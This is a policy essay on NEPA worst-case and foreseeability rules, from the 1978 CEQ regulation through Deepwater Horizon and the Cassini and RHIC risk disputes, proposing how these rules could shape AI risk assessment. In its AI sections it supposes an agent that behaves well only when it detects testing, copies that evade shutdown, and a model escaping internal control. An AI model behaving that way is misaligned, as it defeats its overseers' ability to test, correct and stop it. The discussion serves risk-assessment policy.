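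The government asked the Supreme Court to intervene. The Justice Department's *Reply Brief for the Petitioners* (1984) persuasively distinguished the case from Galveston. The opponents had proved that the spraying would expose people to herbicides, but not that the exposure would make anyone ill. In Galveston, the Sierra Club had shown that a major spill was a real possibility and that serious damage would probably follow. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

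By then BLM had written a worst-case analysis for its spraying around Eugene, and opponents had challenged that too. BLM had assumed that a small enough dose was harmless. The Ninth Circuit found the analysis inadequate in *Save Our Ecosystems v. Clark* (1984). The court said BLM had to assume that the herbicides were unsafe, consider a range of the worst possible effects and estimate how likely they were.

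Accounts differ on what evidence the court had. CEQ, which was preparing to abandon the rule, said the court had ordered an agency to assume a link with cancer even though the agency had found no credible data for one. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Save Our Ecosystems v. Clark* (1984), the judges thought all the available studies contradicted BLM's claim about a harmless dose. In Rosenbaum's account, which lies between these two, the evidence conflicted so much that BLM could reasonably have assumed either that a safe dose existed or that none did. In an ordinary health study, a court might have accepted the assumption of a safe dose as a matter of expert judgment, but in a worst-case analysis the agency had to assume there was none unless that assumption was unreasonable.

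Rosenbaum's version of the ruling is defensible, and it gives drafters a workable instruction for cases where experts disagree. But the Ninth Circuit also used broader language. Masterman reads the decision as requiring a worst case even if no credible data support it, with likelihood considered only afterwards. That reading would remove the base of information on which the Galveston ruling depended.

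A companion case shows how far the second step of the rule could reach. Soon after the Forest Service began spraying in 1979, people in Oregon's Five Rivers Valley reported miscarriages, birth defects and other illnesses. These reports do not prove that the spray was to blame, but the Forest Service did no research of its own and concluded in 1981 that continued spraying would have no significant effect. The court held that the Forest Service had to study the health effects itself and could not simply rely on the EPA's conclusions. It then widened the injunctions to cover all the spraying until both agencies complied.

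### Objections to the rule

At the end of 1984, CEQ asked the public about the rule and received 161 responses, most of which reported problems with it. Businesses and federal agencies sent 91 of them, so this majority is not very surprising.

Many respondents said that the task had no end, because anybody can invent a worse case by adding a variable. McChesney had already asked whether the Galveston analysis should include two supertankers colliding in a heavy storm during the birds' breeding season. Similarly, a nuclear meltdown would be worse on a summer Saturday with the wind blowing towards a crowded beach than at night. Masterman adds that the worst outcome may depend on a long series of assumptions that are all guesses.

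Rosenbaum (1985) replied in *Amending CEQ's Worst Case Analysis Rule* that no court had ever required an agency to find the single worst case. NEPA also requires agencies to consider alternatives, which are infinite in number too, yet courts expect only a reasonable selection. A year earlier, he had suggested that an agency can stop adding complications when they would give the decision-maker no useful information. By that test, the storm at Galveston may belong in the analysis, since bad weather could prevent a clean-up and so change the emergency plan, but a third tanker probably would not change anything.

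This answers the literal version of the objection well. It is less helpful to an official who has to finish an EIS on a deadline, because reasonable people disagree about what is reasonable, as Rosenbaum concedes. An Oregon pesticide case shows the difficulty. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1985), opponents attacked a worst-case analysis because it did not mention that one chemical might cause cancer or that children and chemically sensitive people might suffer more. In a later appeal, summarised in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Oregon Envtl. Council v. Kunzman*, the judges sided with the agency on the cancer risk, finding that the EIS had dealt with it adequately by discussing a substance into which the chemical breaks down.

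Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, raised a more basic problem. He told CEQ in February 1985 that the rule had no discernible connection with the disciplines that had developed rational ways to deal with uncertainty. He therefore found it unsurprising that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis".

Rosenbaum replied that people reason this way all the time. A traveller going to Chicago in September without a weather forecast has no scientific evidence that it will rain, but will at least think about taking an umbrella. He also imagined a power line that would expose many people to a form of radiation whose health effects nobody had studied. Research would take years and cost millions of dollars, but an agency could still describe a worst case in words and then build health monitoring into the project.

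The power line is the better example, because it shows an analysis leading to a precaution that an agency might otherwise have missed. The traveller with the umbrella already knows that it often rains in Chicago, which is a base of information in the Galveston sense, so that example does not support a worst case built without any information. Neither example answers Slovic's complaint about method. They show that it can be sensible to imagine a bad outcome, but not how to choose one or when to stop.

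Agencies did learn to write worst-case analyses that judges would accept. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Northwest Coalition for Alternatives to Pesticides v. Lyng* (1988) records that an appeals court found BLM's analysis sufficient for a weed-control programme in five north-western states. The ruling is some evidence against the claim that nobody could do these analyses, but weaker evidence that they were useful, since an analysis can satisfy a court and still do little to help the official making the decision.

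The third complaint was about cost and delay. CEQ said that litigation was forcing agencies to spend a lot of time and money on analyses that did not help decision-makers, but it gave no figures. Yost (1983), who had led the drafting of the rule as CEQ's general counsel, gave some figures in *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis*. He calculated that fewer than 500 projects a year needed an EIS, and that the rule applied to only a small proportion of those. Plaintiffs had filed 114 NEPA lawsuits in 1981, and courts had published fewer than five decisions on worst-case analysis in four years.

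These numbers are less reassuring than Yost suggests. In 1980 CEQ found that agencies' statements rarely addressed the requirement, and a rule that agencies ignore burdens them very little. Yost was also writing just as the herbicide rulings began. Two years later Rosenbaum called worst-case litigation "a stunningly effective tool" for stopping the spraying. But much of the delay in Oregon came from the agencies' refusal to do the analysis, or to do it properly, and that delay should not be counted as a burden of the rule.

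A student note in a UCLA law journal, *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation* (1989), argues that the rule's success led to its withdrawal, because agencies wanted to be rid of a requirement that made their projects look bad. Rosenbaum also describes the agencies' lobbying as a tactical response to their defeats in court. This explains the agencies' opposition well enough, but it does not show that the rule improved decisions, since an opponent can use a frightening scenario to stop a good project as well as a bad one.

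The best argument for the rule is that improbable disasters happen, and people often take precautions against them. Yost points out that nobody builds a nuclear power station in the middle of San Francisco, although a serious accident there would be very unlikely. For years the nuclear regulator treated a severe reactor accident as too improbable to consider, but it changed its policy after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and CEQ's new regulations. The student note also cites the *Exxon Valdez*, which spilled more than ten million gallons of oil in Alaska in March 1989 and overwhelmed an inadequate clean-up plan.

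Exxon told its shareholders that about 9,000 tankers had passed through safely before. If each passage carried a 1 in 9,000 chance of such a spill, the chance of at least one in 9,000 passages would be about 63 percent. A spill that is unlikely on any single voyage can therefore be more likely than not over the life of a terminal. An "indication of probability" is of little use unless the assessor also gives the period or number of trips it covers.

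CEQ nevertheless replaced the rule in 1986, and the Supreme Court held in the ski resort case that NEPA itself did not require a worst case.

### Applying the rule to an AI developer

Suppose a company wants to sell an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision. Customers will let it work inside their computer systems for months, but the longest safety test lasted three days. The Corps was in a similar position with its 24-hour model.

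Under the 1978 rule, the company would first have to disclose that nobody had observed the agent for longer than three days. If a longer test was essential to the choice between a full release, a limited release and a delay, the company would have to run it unless the cost was exorbitant. The rule did not define "exorbitant". A company would no doubt argue that losing three months to a competitor qualifies, and an AI rule should settle in advance whether it does.

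Some gaps would remain after any test. The agent might behave well only because it can tell it is being tested, and the company might have no reliable way to find out. The company would then have to weigh the need for the release against the possible harm. If it went ahead, it would have to write a worst case that used known facts to project beyond the test, such as how many copies will run, which systems they can reach, whether they all share the same faults, and how quickly staff can shut them down. A suitable spectrum of events might run from one copy deleting a customer's records, through many copies failing in the same way on the same day, to copies evading shutdown across several customers. The company would also have to indicate how likely each event was, and over what period.

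The Oregon cases would add stricter duties. A company could not assume its safeguards would work if similar ones had failed before, just as the Forest Service could not assume it would prevent landslides. If experts reasonably disagreed about whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, the worst-case analysis would have to assume that it could. A hospital that bought the agent might have to test it in its own setting instead of relying on the developer's safety report.

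Timing would also matter. In a case about offshore oil leases, a divided appeals court let the government postpone its worst-case analysis because the government could still refuse permission to drill at a later stage. Rosenbaum takes this to mean that the analysis can wait until the last decision that could prevent the disaster. If anyone will be able to download a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), that decision comes before publication, because the developer cannot recall the copies. If a model might escape control inside the company, the decision comes before staff start using the model, and perhaps during training.

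Opponents could misuse such a rule as easily as they could at Galveston. A critic might demand a scenario in which the agent fails during a war, on a public holiday, while the shutdown system is under repair. A reviewer can check separately whether each added condition has its own evidence, whether the release makes the disaster significantly more likely, and whether including the condition would change a safeguard or the decision. If removing the holiday leaves the emergency plan unchanged, the holiday only makes the scenario more frightening.

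The developer's misuse is harder to see. The duty applies only when information is missing, so an assessor can avoid it by claiming to know. BLM avoided assuming the worst by asserting that a safe dose existed, and the Corps drew a conclusion about "any spill" from a model of an average one. An AI company could do the same by writing that its agent "does not resist shutdown" when it has only three days of tests. A reviewer should compare the most confident sentences in the assessment with the length, conditions and number of the tests behind them. If the tests don't support a sentence, the company has an undisclosed gap in its knowledge, and the duty to analyse a worst case may already apply.

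## Requiring only reasonably foreseeable catastrophes

CEQ's 1986 foreseeability rule no longer required agencies to analyze the worst case, but they still had to discuss unlikely catastrophes that credible scientific evidence supported. NEPA itself and the EU's AI Act now use the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" without CEQ's definition, so that definition may help people apply those laws.

### From a probability threshold to an evidence test

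CEQ first tried to narrow the worst-case rule without rewriting it. In August 1983 it published draft guidance that would have applied the rule only to harms above an initial threshold of probability. According to the Federal Register (1986), some commenters agreed, but others objected that the threshold would weaken the analysis of improbable, severe harms. CEQ withdrew the draft in 1984.

The objectors had a good point. The worst-case rule existed mainly for improbable disasters, and it applied when important information was missing, which is when an agency is least able to judge whether a harm has crossed a threshold.

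CEQ then asked the public about the rule itself. Most of the 161 responses reported problems with it but accepted that agencies had to consider possible harm even when information was missing. Many respondents thought the rule, or the courts' recent readings of it, required agencies to go beyond the rule of reason, and wanted CEQ to write that principle into the text. After a public meeting in March 1985, CEQ voted to amend the rule. It published a proposal in August and received 184 comments.

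| Type of commenter | Comments |
|---|---|
| Business and industry | 81 |
| Private citizens | 39 |
| Public interest groups | 30 |
| Federal agencies | 15 |
| State governments | 14 |
| Local governments | 4 |
| Member of Congress | 1 |

Businesses and federal agencies sent 96 of the comments, just over half. CEQ reported that a majority favoured an amendment and supported its general approach, but didn't report how each group divided. The majority therefore doesn't show whether support went much beyond the organisations that had to write or pay for the studies.

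The critics won some changes. The proposal had asked agencies only for "reasonable efforts" to find missing information that was important "in [their] judgment". Commenters called this lax, and CEQ restored the stricter 1978 standard of exorbitant cost. The proposal had also told agencies to evaluate the scientific evidence. Commenters pointed out that an agency could do this by criticising the available studies without predicting harm, so CEQ rewrote the sentence to require agencies to evaluate the harm itself.

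CEQ published the final rule on 25 April 1986, and it took effect on 27 May. It was the only substantive amendment to the 1978 regulations until 2020.

### The text of the 1986 rule

The rule applied when an agency was evaluating "reasonably foreseeable significant adverse effects" in an EIS and information was incomplete or unavailable. The agency always had to disclose the gap. If it could not fill the gap, because the cost was exorbitant or because nobody knew how, the EIS had to include four things:

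1. a statement that the information was incomplete or unavailable
2. a statement of how the information was relevant to evaluating the foreseeable harm
3. a summary of the existing credible scientific evidence about the harm
4. the agency's own evaluation of the harm, using theoretical approaches or research methods "generally accepted in the scientific community".

The last sentence of the rule defined "reasonably foreseeable" to include impacts with catastrophic consequences "even if their probability of occurrence is low", provided that the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence, did not rest on pure conjecture, and was within the rule of reason.

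These conditions overlap considerably. CEQ described the evidence requirement as a component of the rule of reason, and an analysis supported by credible evidence can hardly be pure conjecture. The rule of reason may still add something, because CEQ explained it by quoting a 1974 decision that an EIS need not discuss "remote and highly speculative consequences". An agency might cite the word "remote" to justify omitting a well-documented but very rare accident. That argument should fail, because the decision joined the two adjectives with "and", and the catastrophe sentence expressly rules out low probability as an excuse.

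The order of the tests creates a harder problem. One commenter wanted CEQ to say that scientific credibility was the threshold for applying the rule. CEQ refused, explaining that missing information triggered the duty and that credibility was a standard for the evidence an agency then used. This design is sensible, but the rule's text doesn't quite achieve it. The duty covered only reasonably foreseeable effects, and a low-probability catastrophe counted as reasonably foreseeable only if credible evidence supported the analysis. An agency that found no such evidence could conclude that the rule had never applied and omit even the statement that information was missing.

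The 1978 rule did not allow this, because its duty to disclose gaps covered all significant adverse effects. CEQ said it had added "reasonably foreseeable" to the opening words for consistency, clarity and readability. For a poorly studied danger, the addition could determine whether an agency discloses the gap or says nothing about it.

### What survived from the 1978 rule

| Subject | 1978 worst-case rule | 1986 foreseeability rule |
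|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Significant adverse effects | Reasonably foreseeable significant adverse effects |
| Disclosing a gap | Always | Always, for foreseeable effects |
| Obtaining essential information | Required unless the overall cost is exorbitant | The same |
| Weighing the need for the project against the risk | Required while writing the EIS | Left to the final decision |
| If the agency cannot obtain the information | Worst-case analysis | Relevance of the gap, summary of credible evidence, evaluation by accepted methods |
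| Likelihood | The agency must indicate it | Optional |
| Unlikely catastrophes | Covered, with no evidence test in the text | Covered on the three conditions |

CEQ also fixed the gap that Rosenbaum had noticed in the old text. An agency that could not obtain relevant information now had to make the same four statements, whether the obstacle was cost or the state of the science.

CEQ moved the weighing of need against risk because it thought an official would do this better after reading the whole EIS and the public's comments. Its reasoning on likelihood was less convincing. When a commenter asked for a duty to state the probability of each harm, CEQ replied that it encouraged such data when they were fairly reliable and would help put the analysis in perspective. The old rule had required only an indication of likelihood, not a figure that an agency might have to invent. Without that indication,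 an official can't do much with a description of a catastrophe.

Under the Federal Register notice, an agency deciding whether research cost too much was to consider the "overall costs" in light of the needs of its programme. CEQ did not want the phrase to require agencies to compare the cost of research with the severity of the harm. The phrase therefore gave an agency that faced a possible nuclear accident no greater duty to pay for research than one that faced the loss of a few fish.

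The rules differed most when experts disagreed. Under both, the loss of a supertanker at Galveston belonged in the EIS, because everyone understood how oil spills happen. The Oregon herbicide case would probably have come out differently under the 1986 rule. The Ninth Circuit had required the government to assume that no dose was safe. Under the 1986 rule, the agency had to report "responsible opposing views" that met the evidence standard, but could then adopt whichever view it found most convincing, including the view that some doses were safe.

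Two student papers disagreed about how much had changed. *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation*, a 1989 UCLA note, argued that CEQ had mainly removed an offensive name, since both rules covered improbable catastrophes and courts had already excluded pure conjecture. The note urged judges to keep using the worst-case decisions as a guide, but acknowledged that judges could use the new phrases to demand less from agencies.

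Weiss (1988), in *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements*, welcomed the amendment as a real change and described the new test as a "qualitative probability threshold". That label is slightly misleading because the test depends mostly on the quality of the evidence, so a one-in-a-million accident with good evidence passes, while a quite likely one with poor evidence may fail. Weiss also thought the amendment would not be enough, since agencies would have to make major changes in how they wrote impact statements, and doubted that new wording alone would bring these about.

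### The deer of the Methow Valley

The Ninth Circuit kept requiring worst-case analyses after CEQ repealed the rule. It did so in a case about a dam on a tributary of Oregon's Rogue River and again in the case about the ski resort in Washington State. The Supreme Court settled the question when it reviewed the ski resort case.

The developer had applied in 1978 to build the resort on Sandy Butte, a 6,000-foot mountain. In the EIS, the Forest Service recommended a permit for 16 lifts and up to 8,200 skiers at a time. The state's Department of Game warned that the local herd of more than 30,000 mule deer could shrink by over half, costing businesses more than $3 million a year. The Forest Service put the possible loss at 15 percent. It summarised the state's view in the EIS and said the loss was hard to estimate because nobody knew where private owners would build.

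The Ninth Circuit ruled in 1987 that if the Forest Service could not get adequate information about the herd, it had to analyse the worst case. The court reasoned that the repeal made no difference because the 1978 rule had merely codified what courts already required under NEPA. If that was right, CEQ had no power to remove the requirement. The argument came from the Fifth Circuit's Galveston decision, which said the rule codified principles created by judges.

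On 1 May 1989 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this history, citing Weiss's note in support. Before 1978, courts had required agencies to describe environmental effects even under substantial uncertainty, but had not told them to use a worst case. The justices read the Galveston decision narrowly, saying that CEQ had codified only the principle that an EIS must consider how probable its predicted effects are. NEPA's text did not require agencies to deal with uncertainty "exclusively in this manner", meaning through worst-case analysis.

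Yost, who had led the drafting of the 1978 rule, had given a different account, quoted in the UCLA note. He thought the requirement existed before the regulations, though not under that name. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, since the duty to address uncertainty is clearly older than 1978. But no earlier decision that the Ninth Circuit relied on had ordered an agency to describe the worst outcome, so the Supreme Court probably had the stronger argument.

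The justices then had to decide whether to accept the new rule. Courts gave CEQ's regulations substantial deference, but could give less if CEQ had contradicted its own earlier position. The Court found that heavy criticism of the old rule gave CEQ good reason to change it. It also accepted CEQ's explanation that focusing on foreseeable impacts would produce the information that mattered most to the public and to the decision. It did not investigate whether worst-case analyses had wasted agencies' time.

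The decision therefore supports CEQ's authority to choose the new rule more strongly than it supports the rule's merits. The Court said that the 1978 rule may well have been a permissible application of NEPA too. The case also did not test the sentence about catastrophes, because some loss of deer was likely and the dispute was about its size. The Forest Service still had to revise its EIS for other reasons, and the Court allowed it to use the new rule.

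The *Exxon Valdez* ran aground on 24 March 1989, after the lawyers had argued the case and 38 days before the justices decided it. The UCLA note accused the justices of ignoring a timely example of why worst-case analysis was needed. Its author did most of the research while working that spring for an environmental law group in Juneau, Alaska. The opinion never mentions the spill, but the case depended on what Congress had required in 1969, which an accident in 1989 could not change. A tanker spill would also have easily met the 1986 test, so although the accident is a good reason to study unlikely disasters, it is a weak reason to prefer the older rule.

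### What the regulator assumed before Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010, a blowout (an uncontrolled release of oil and gas from a well) destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven people. Oil flowed into the Gulf for months. BP had leased the rig, and the Interior Department's Minerals Management Service had approved the drilling. *Worst Case and the Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (Houck, 2010) traced what the agency's environmental reviews had assumed about a large spill. Houck had already taken a side on worst-case analysis, having written to CEQ in January 1985 to oppose a narrower rule.

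The regulator wrote one EIS for its national leasing programme and another for 11 lease sales in the Gulf, including the one at which BP bought its tract. In the first, it described large spills as unlikely and their effects as mostly brief and local, basing its forecast on the average of past spills. In the second, it estimated that between 400 and 21,000 barrels would escape over 40 years, and that a complete loss of well control would last "half a day". It expected fish to swim away from the oil, though Houck notes that oysters cannot swim away. It also expected the oil to rise quickly to the surface, where workers could find and remove it.

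The first EIS had promised more detailed reviews at each later stage, but the later reviews were shorter. For the lease sale, the regulator wrote an environmental assessment that found no new impacts. For exploration, the stage BP had reached when the well blew out, the regulator relied on a general exemption for routine activities with minimal effects. No document in the series analysed a catastrophic blowout.

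There was plenty of evidence to use. One of the regulator's own studies had counted 39 blowouts between 1992 and 2006. Another found that blowout preventers, the sea-floor devices that are supposed to seal a well in an emergency, had failed 117 times in two years. Ixtoc, a Mexican well in the Gulf, had taken many months to bring under control. In 2003 a pipe broke at another BP rig, and a federal report concluded that if the preventer had not worked, more oil would have escaped in a week than the *Exxon Valdez* spilled.

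On this evidence, a deepwater blowout was reasonably foreseeable as CEQ had defined the term. The mechanism was familiar, the regulator had data, and a low probability did not justify leaving the risk out of the analysis. The main failure was therefore in applying the rule, much as Weiss had feared.

Houck also blames the wording, arguing that the opening words, "reasonably foreseeable", encouraged agencies to dismiss any disaster that had not yet happened before they reached the definition at the end. After the words "worst case" were removed, courts largely stopped enforcing the duty. Houck found only a rare exception, a 1991 case in which a judge rebuked the Energy Department for refusing to consider the most serious risks of transporting spent nuclear fuel. He recommends removing the foreseeability threshold for catastrophes and restoring the name "worst case".

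Houck's first complaint has some force, since busy officials do read opening sentences more carefully than definitions. The case for the name "worst case" is weaker, because two other sets of rules for offshore wells used those words. Offshore leasing regulations told companies to state the largest possible release and how long a relief well would take. The Oil Pollution Act required response plans for a worst-case spill. The regulator waived blowout response plans if the expected effects were within the range that its earlier reviews had called insignificant, and it let companies certify on a short form that they could respond. The wildlife expert named in BP's plan had been dead for four years. Houck replies that the optimistic NEPA reviews undermined these other duties. That is plausible, but it also means that the words "worst case" gave little protection once the regulator had accepted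 the reassuring forecast.

The rule had two other weaknesses that probably mattered more than its wording. CEQ said in 1986 that the analysis belonged only in a full EIS, because an environmental assessment should be brief. The duty therefore did not cover the lease-sale assessment or the exemption for exploration, although officials knew most about the particular well at those stages. The duty also applied only when information was missing, and a regulator that confidently predicted that a loss of control would last half a day had not acknowledged any gap in its information.

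The 1978 rule had the second weakness too. It might still have worked better in the Gulf, because opponents could have cited the Galveston decision, which ruled against a very similar mistake. But someone would have had to sue, and Houck concedes that environmental groups raised few questions about drilling there.

Houck also describes what he calls "risk creep". Drilling moved from dry land to wetlands, open water and then ever greater depths, and no single step seemed new enough to need a new kind of study. The number of active deepwater wells in the Gulf rose from 17 to 141 in a decade. The average spill in that history was a poor guide to spills from the deepest wells. AI developers who release a series of models, each a little more capable than the last, could make the same mistake if they forecast accidents from the record of earlier models.

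### The 2023 amendment and the end of CEQ's rules

Congress wrote "reasonably foreseeable" into NEPA in June 2023 but did not define the phrase or copy CEQ's sentence about catastrophes. That left the treatment of unlikely disasters to CEQ's regulations, which CEQ rescinded less than two years later.

The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) removed its earlier rules through an interim rule of 25 February 2025, which took effect that April, and a final rule of 8 January 2026. The public sent about 108,000 submissions, some 90,000 of them form letters, and none changed the outcome. CEQ said it acted because it lacked authority and was not reconsidering the substance of the rules, so it dropped the sentence about catastrophes without deciding that the sentence was wrong.

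Alan Hill, the CEQ chairman who had signed the 1986 rule, told a Senate subcommittee in June 1989 that the regulations were based solely on an executive order and were open to challenge. He asked Congress for clear statutory authority, which it still had not provided when President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

Each agency now writes its own NEPA procedures. The Council on Environmental Quality recommends its *Agency NEPA Procedures Template*, which accompanied its September 2025 guidance, but agencies may depart from it. Under the template, if an agency cannot obtain information about a reasonably foreseeable effect at a reasonable cost, or nobody knows how to obtain it, the agency need only make clear that the information is lacking. It does not have to explain why the gap matters, summarise the evidence or evaluate the harm despite the gap. Agencies can also forgo research more easily,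 since its cost now has to be only unreasonable rather than exorbitant.

The template defines a "reasonably foreseeable" effect as one likely enough that an ordinarily prudent person would weigh it before deciding. It does not mention low-probability catastrophes. The definition begins with likelihood, and the template adds that agencies should generally ignore effects that are remote in time or place or result from a long causal chain. An agency would therefore find it easier to defend leaving out a rare disaster under this text than under the 1986 rule. An opponent could still argue that prudent people consider unlikely disasters, as they do when they insure a house against fire.

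Agencies can also change their procedures faster than before. The Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) moved most of its procedures into a handbook, partly so that the department could change policy more quickly. The Department of Energy, which also keeps procedures outside the Code of Federal Regulations, announced a further revision of them in *DOE NEPA Implementing Procedures (July 13, 2026)*.

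Interior kept one safeguard relevant to the Deepwater Horizon problem. Its regulations still list "extraordinary circumstances" in which officials cannot use a routine exemption, including highly uncertain and potentially significant effects and unique or unknown environmental risks. Uncertainty at this early stage is therefore a reason for more study. But the regulator had a similar list before 2010, which Houck says included new or unusual technology, and it exempted deepwater exploration anyway.

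### The 1986 wording as a model for AI

The 1986 rule no longer binds any agency. CEQ has said that an agency defending a completed review in court may still cite the version of CEQ's regulations that applied when it completed the review. Opponents of new projects can cite the Supreme Court's statement in the ski resort case that courts required agencies to describe harm under substantial uncertainty even before 1978, and may argue from it that agencies must do more than admit ignorance. But they cannot demand the four statements, because the Court had deferred to a regulation that no longer exists, and since *Seven County* judges have owed agencies more deference on the contents of an EIS.

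The wording never had authority over AI laws, but a drafter can still borrow it. It would be most useful for defining "reasonably foreseeable", which Article 9 of the EU's AI Act leaves unexplained, or "foreseeable" in California's SB 53. If a regulator adopted the catastrophe sentence as guidance, companies could no longer argue that a harm is unforeseeable merely because it is rare.

Under the 1986 rule, the company whose AI agent nobody has tested for longer than three days would disclose this and explain why longer use matters, for instance because faults might build up or spread between customers. It would summarise the credible evidence on how such agents fail, including studies by its critics, and use accepted methods to evaluate the possible harm. It would not have to assume that the agent will evade shutdown, though the Oregon decisions might have required that assumption. It could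 report that experts disagree and adopt the more reassuring view.

An analysis limited to reasonably foreseeable catastrophes is easier to write and check than a worst-case analysis, and it gives opponents less room to add aggravating conditions such as storms and public holidays. But an AI developer controls much of the evidence. BLM's critics could read herbicide studies by other scientists, whereas outsiders often cannot run long experiments on an unreleased model. Under an evidence test, a company that has done little research on a danger may have less to report than one that has looked hard for it, and the circularity in the 1986 text would allow the first company to report nothing.

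A drafter can remove the loop by separating the two duties. The assessor would disclose important gaps in its knowledge about any catastrophic harm it has considered, and the evidence test would determine only how much analysis each harm receives. If a harm fails the test, the assessor would name it and say what evidence is missing. This takes a few lines per scenario and gives a reviewer something to question.

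The research duty should also depend more on how much harm a failure could cause. CEQ let agencies judge the cost of research against the needs of their programmes, and a company that applied the same standard could call research too expensive whenever it delayed a release. An AI rule could instead require that the more people a failure might kill, the more time and money the developer spends on finding out whether it can happen.

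Finally, the duty should also apply to shorter reviews of the same activity. Under the EU's Code of Practice, for example, a company can skip outside evaluation of a new model that is as safe as an earlier one. Before relying on that exception, the company could have to show that its earlier assessment analysed the catastrophe in question, rather than leaving the analysis for a later document that nobody wrote, as the Gulf reviews did.

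## Separating credible evidence from conjecture

An evidence standard has to define what counts as evidence that a catastrophe could happen when none like it has happened before. Officials assessing the risk of oil spills can study earlier spills, but a new technology may cause a disaster with no earlier examples. A standard that requires examples would exclude every such disaster until the first one occurs. The standard still has to exclude some claims, though, so it can't accept everything that nobody can disprove.

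### What CEQ meant by credible evidence

When CEQ proposed the foreseeability rule, many commenters asked it to define "credible scientific evidence", and some suggested definitions. CEQ declined, explaining in the Federal Register that agencies' activities varied too much for a narrow definition. It pointed instead to the rule's phrase about theoretical approaches or research methods "generally accepted in the scientific community". CEQ admitted that this phrase was broad, and expected that in many cases it would cover common professional practices such as literature searches and peer review.

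CEQ used a dictionary to define "credible" and "scientific". "Credible" meant capable of being believed. When one commenter wanted to delete the word so that agencies would consider all information, CEQ replied that information unworthy of belief had no place in an EIS. "Scientific" meant that the evidence came from "methodological activity, discipline or study". CEQ gave this definition, which covers more than laboratory science, to reassure a commenter who feared that the word would exclude economic, historical and sociological information.

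CEQ also refused to prescribe a method, such as formal risk assessment, partly because scientific developments might soon make it outdated.

The word "theoretical" is probably the most useful part of CEQ's phrase for a new technology, because it let an agency analyse a disaster on the strength of accepted theory, without waiting for an accident. Only the approach or method had to be generally accepted, not the prediction it produced. If a scientist used a standard method and reached a conclusion that most colleagues rejected, the agency had to report it as a responsible opposing view. CEQ said an agency could not simply select the one concept that supported its own position. However, the EIS did not have to include dissenting views that were not based on a recognised method.

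CEQ did not specify how much support a scenario needed. A scenario about an unfamiliar technology might be "capable of being believed," which is a low standard, without being "generally accepted," which is a higher one. CEQ planned to publish guidance with hypothetical examples, which would be the most useful aid for drafters. The nearest substitute is a group of lawsuits about spacecraft and particle colliders, in which people feared disasters they knew mainly from theory or disputed calculations.

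### The Cassini space probe

NASA's Cassini probe left for Saturn in October 1997 with 72.3 pounds of plutonium-238. Generators turned heat from the decaying plutonium into electricity. Thin clothing or a few inches of air will stop plutonium-238's radiation, but inhaled particles can cause cancer. Cassini's route took it back past Earth in August 1999 to gain speed from the planet's gravity. Critics feared that a small navigational error would send the probe into the atmosphere, where it would burn up and spread plutonium around the world.

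It was well established that a spacecraft burning up on re-entry could spread plutonium widely, but the size of the risk was disputed. In 1964 a satellite carrying 2.2 pounds of plutonium had burned up after a failed launch, and researchers later found traces of it in soil from both hemispheres. NASA put the chance of an accidental re-entry during the fly-by at less than one in a million. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, calculates from NASA's EIS that the agency expected about 5,000 deaths if it happened. The physicist Michio Kaku thought 200,000 was a fairer estimate. Emeritus professors John Gofman and Ernest Sternglass suggested up to 1 million and up to 40 million respectively, the latter 8,000 times NASA's figure.

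An evidence standard therefore has to apply to each estimate as well as the scenario. Under CEQ's wording, a critic's figure belonged in the EIS if an accepted method produced it. Neither the critic's academic title nor NASA's reputation would have been enough to justify relying on a figure.

Opponents of NASA's Cassini mission sued six days before the planned launch. In *Hawaii County Green Party v. Clinton* (1997), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii refused to stop the launch. Its written order is dated two days after Cassini left. Judge David Ezra called the challenge to NASA's weighing of risks and benefits "essentially conjecture at this point". Much of the plaintiffs' evidence concerned plutonium, solar power and earlier missions in general, and little of it addressed how NASA had reached its decision on Cassini. NASA had shown that it considered accidents and health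 effects, and the judge would not second-guess its expertise.

In that ruling, "conjecture" described the plaintiffs' criticisms of NASA, not the accident, which NASA had analysed itself. The judge found only that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to win, and did not decide whether 5,000 was a better estimate than 200,000.

The plaintiffs argued that NASA had grossly underestimated the likelihood of the 1986 space shuttle *Challenger* disaster, and that its estimates for Cassini were no more reliable. This argument deserved more attention, because an assessor's past forecasts are evidence about its present ones. An AI rule could require companies to report how their earlier predictions about their models turned out.

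### Strangelets at Brookhaven

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory raised a harder problem because nobody had ever observed the supposed hazard. Since 2000, the collider has smashed atomic nuclei together at almost the speed of light to recreate conditions just after the Big Bang. People feared it might produce a strangelet, a particle of hypothetical "strange matter". A dangerous strangelet would convert the ordinary matter it touched into more strange matter and, after years or decades, might reduce the Earth to a dense sphere about a hundred metres across.

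Physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson listed the conditions for a strangelet disaster at the RHIC collider. Strangelets would have to exist, form reasonably stable lumps and carry a negative charge, and the collider would have to be able to make them. Glashow and Wilson thought stable lumps unlikely and production at RHIC exceedingly unlikely, and noted that theory strongly favoured a positive charge. They still considered the question fair. Their list is a good model for any assessment of a speculative disaster because it lets readers see which step is weakest.

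Brookhaven appointed four physicists to study the danger. Three others did a separate study at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, which was planning a similar experiment. Neither team could test the collider safely in advance, so both looked for a natural process that resembled it. They used cosmic rays, which include heavy nuclei that travel at enormous speeds. The Brookhaven panel reasoned that if collisions between heavy nuclei made dangerous strangelets, cosmic rays would probably have destroyed the Moon by now. The team at CERN considered cosmic rays that collide in space. Any dangerous strangelets from those collisions should have fallen into stars and made them explode, and astronomers would have seen more explosions than they have. Both teams concluded that the collider was safe.

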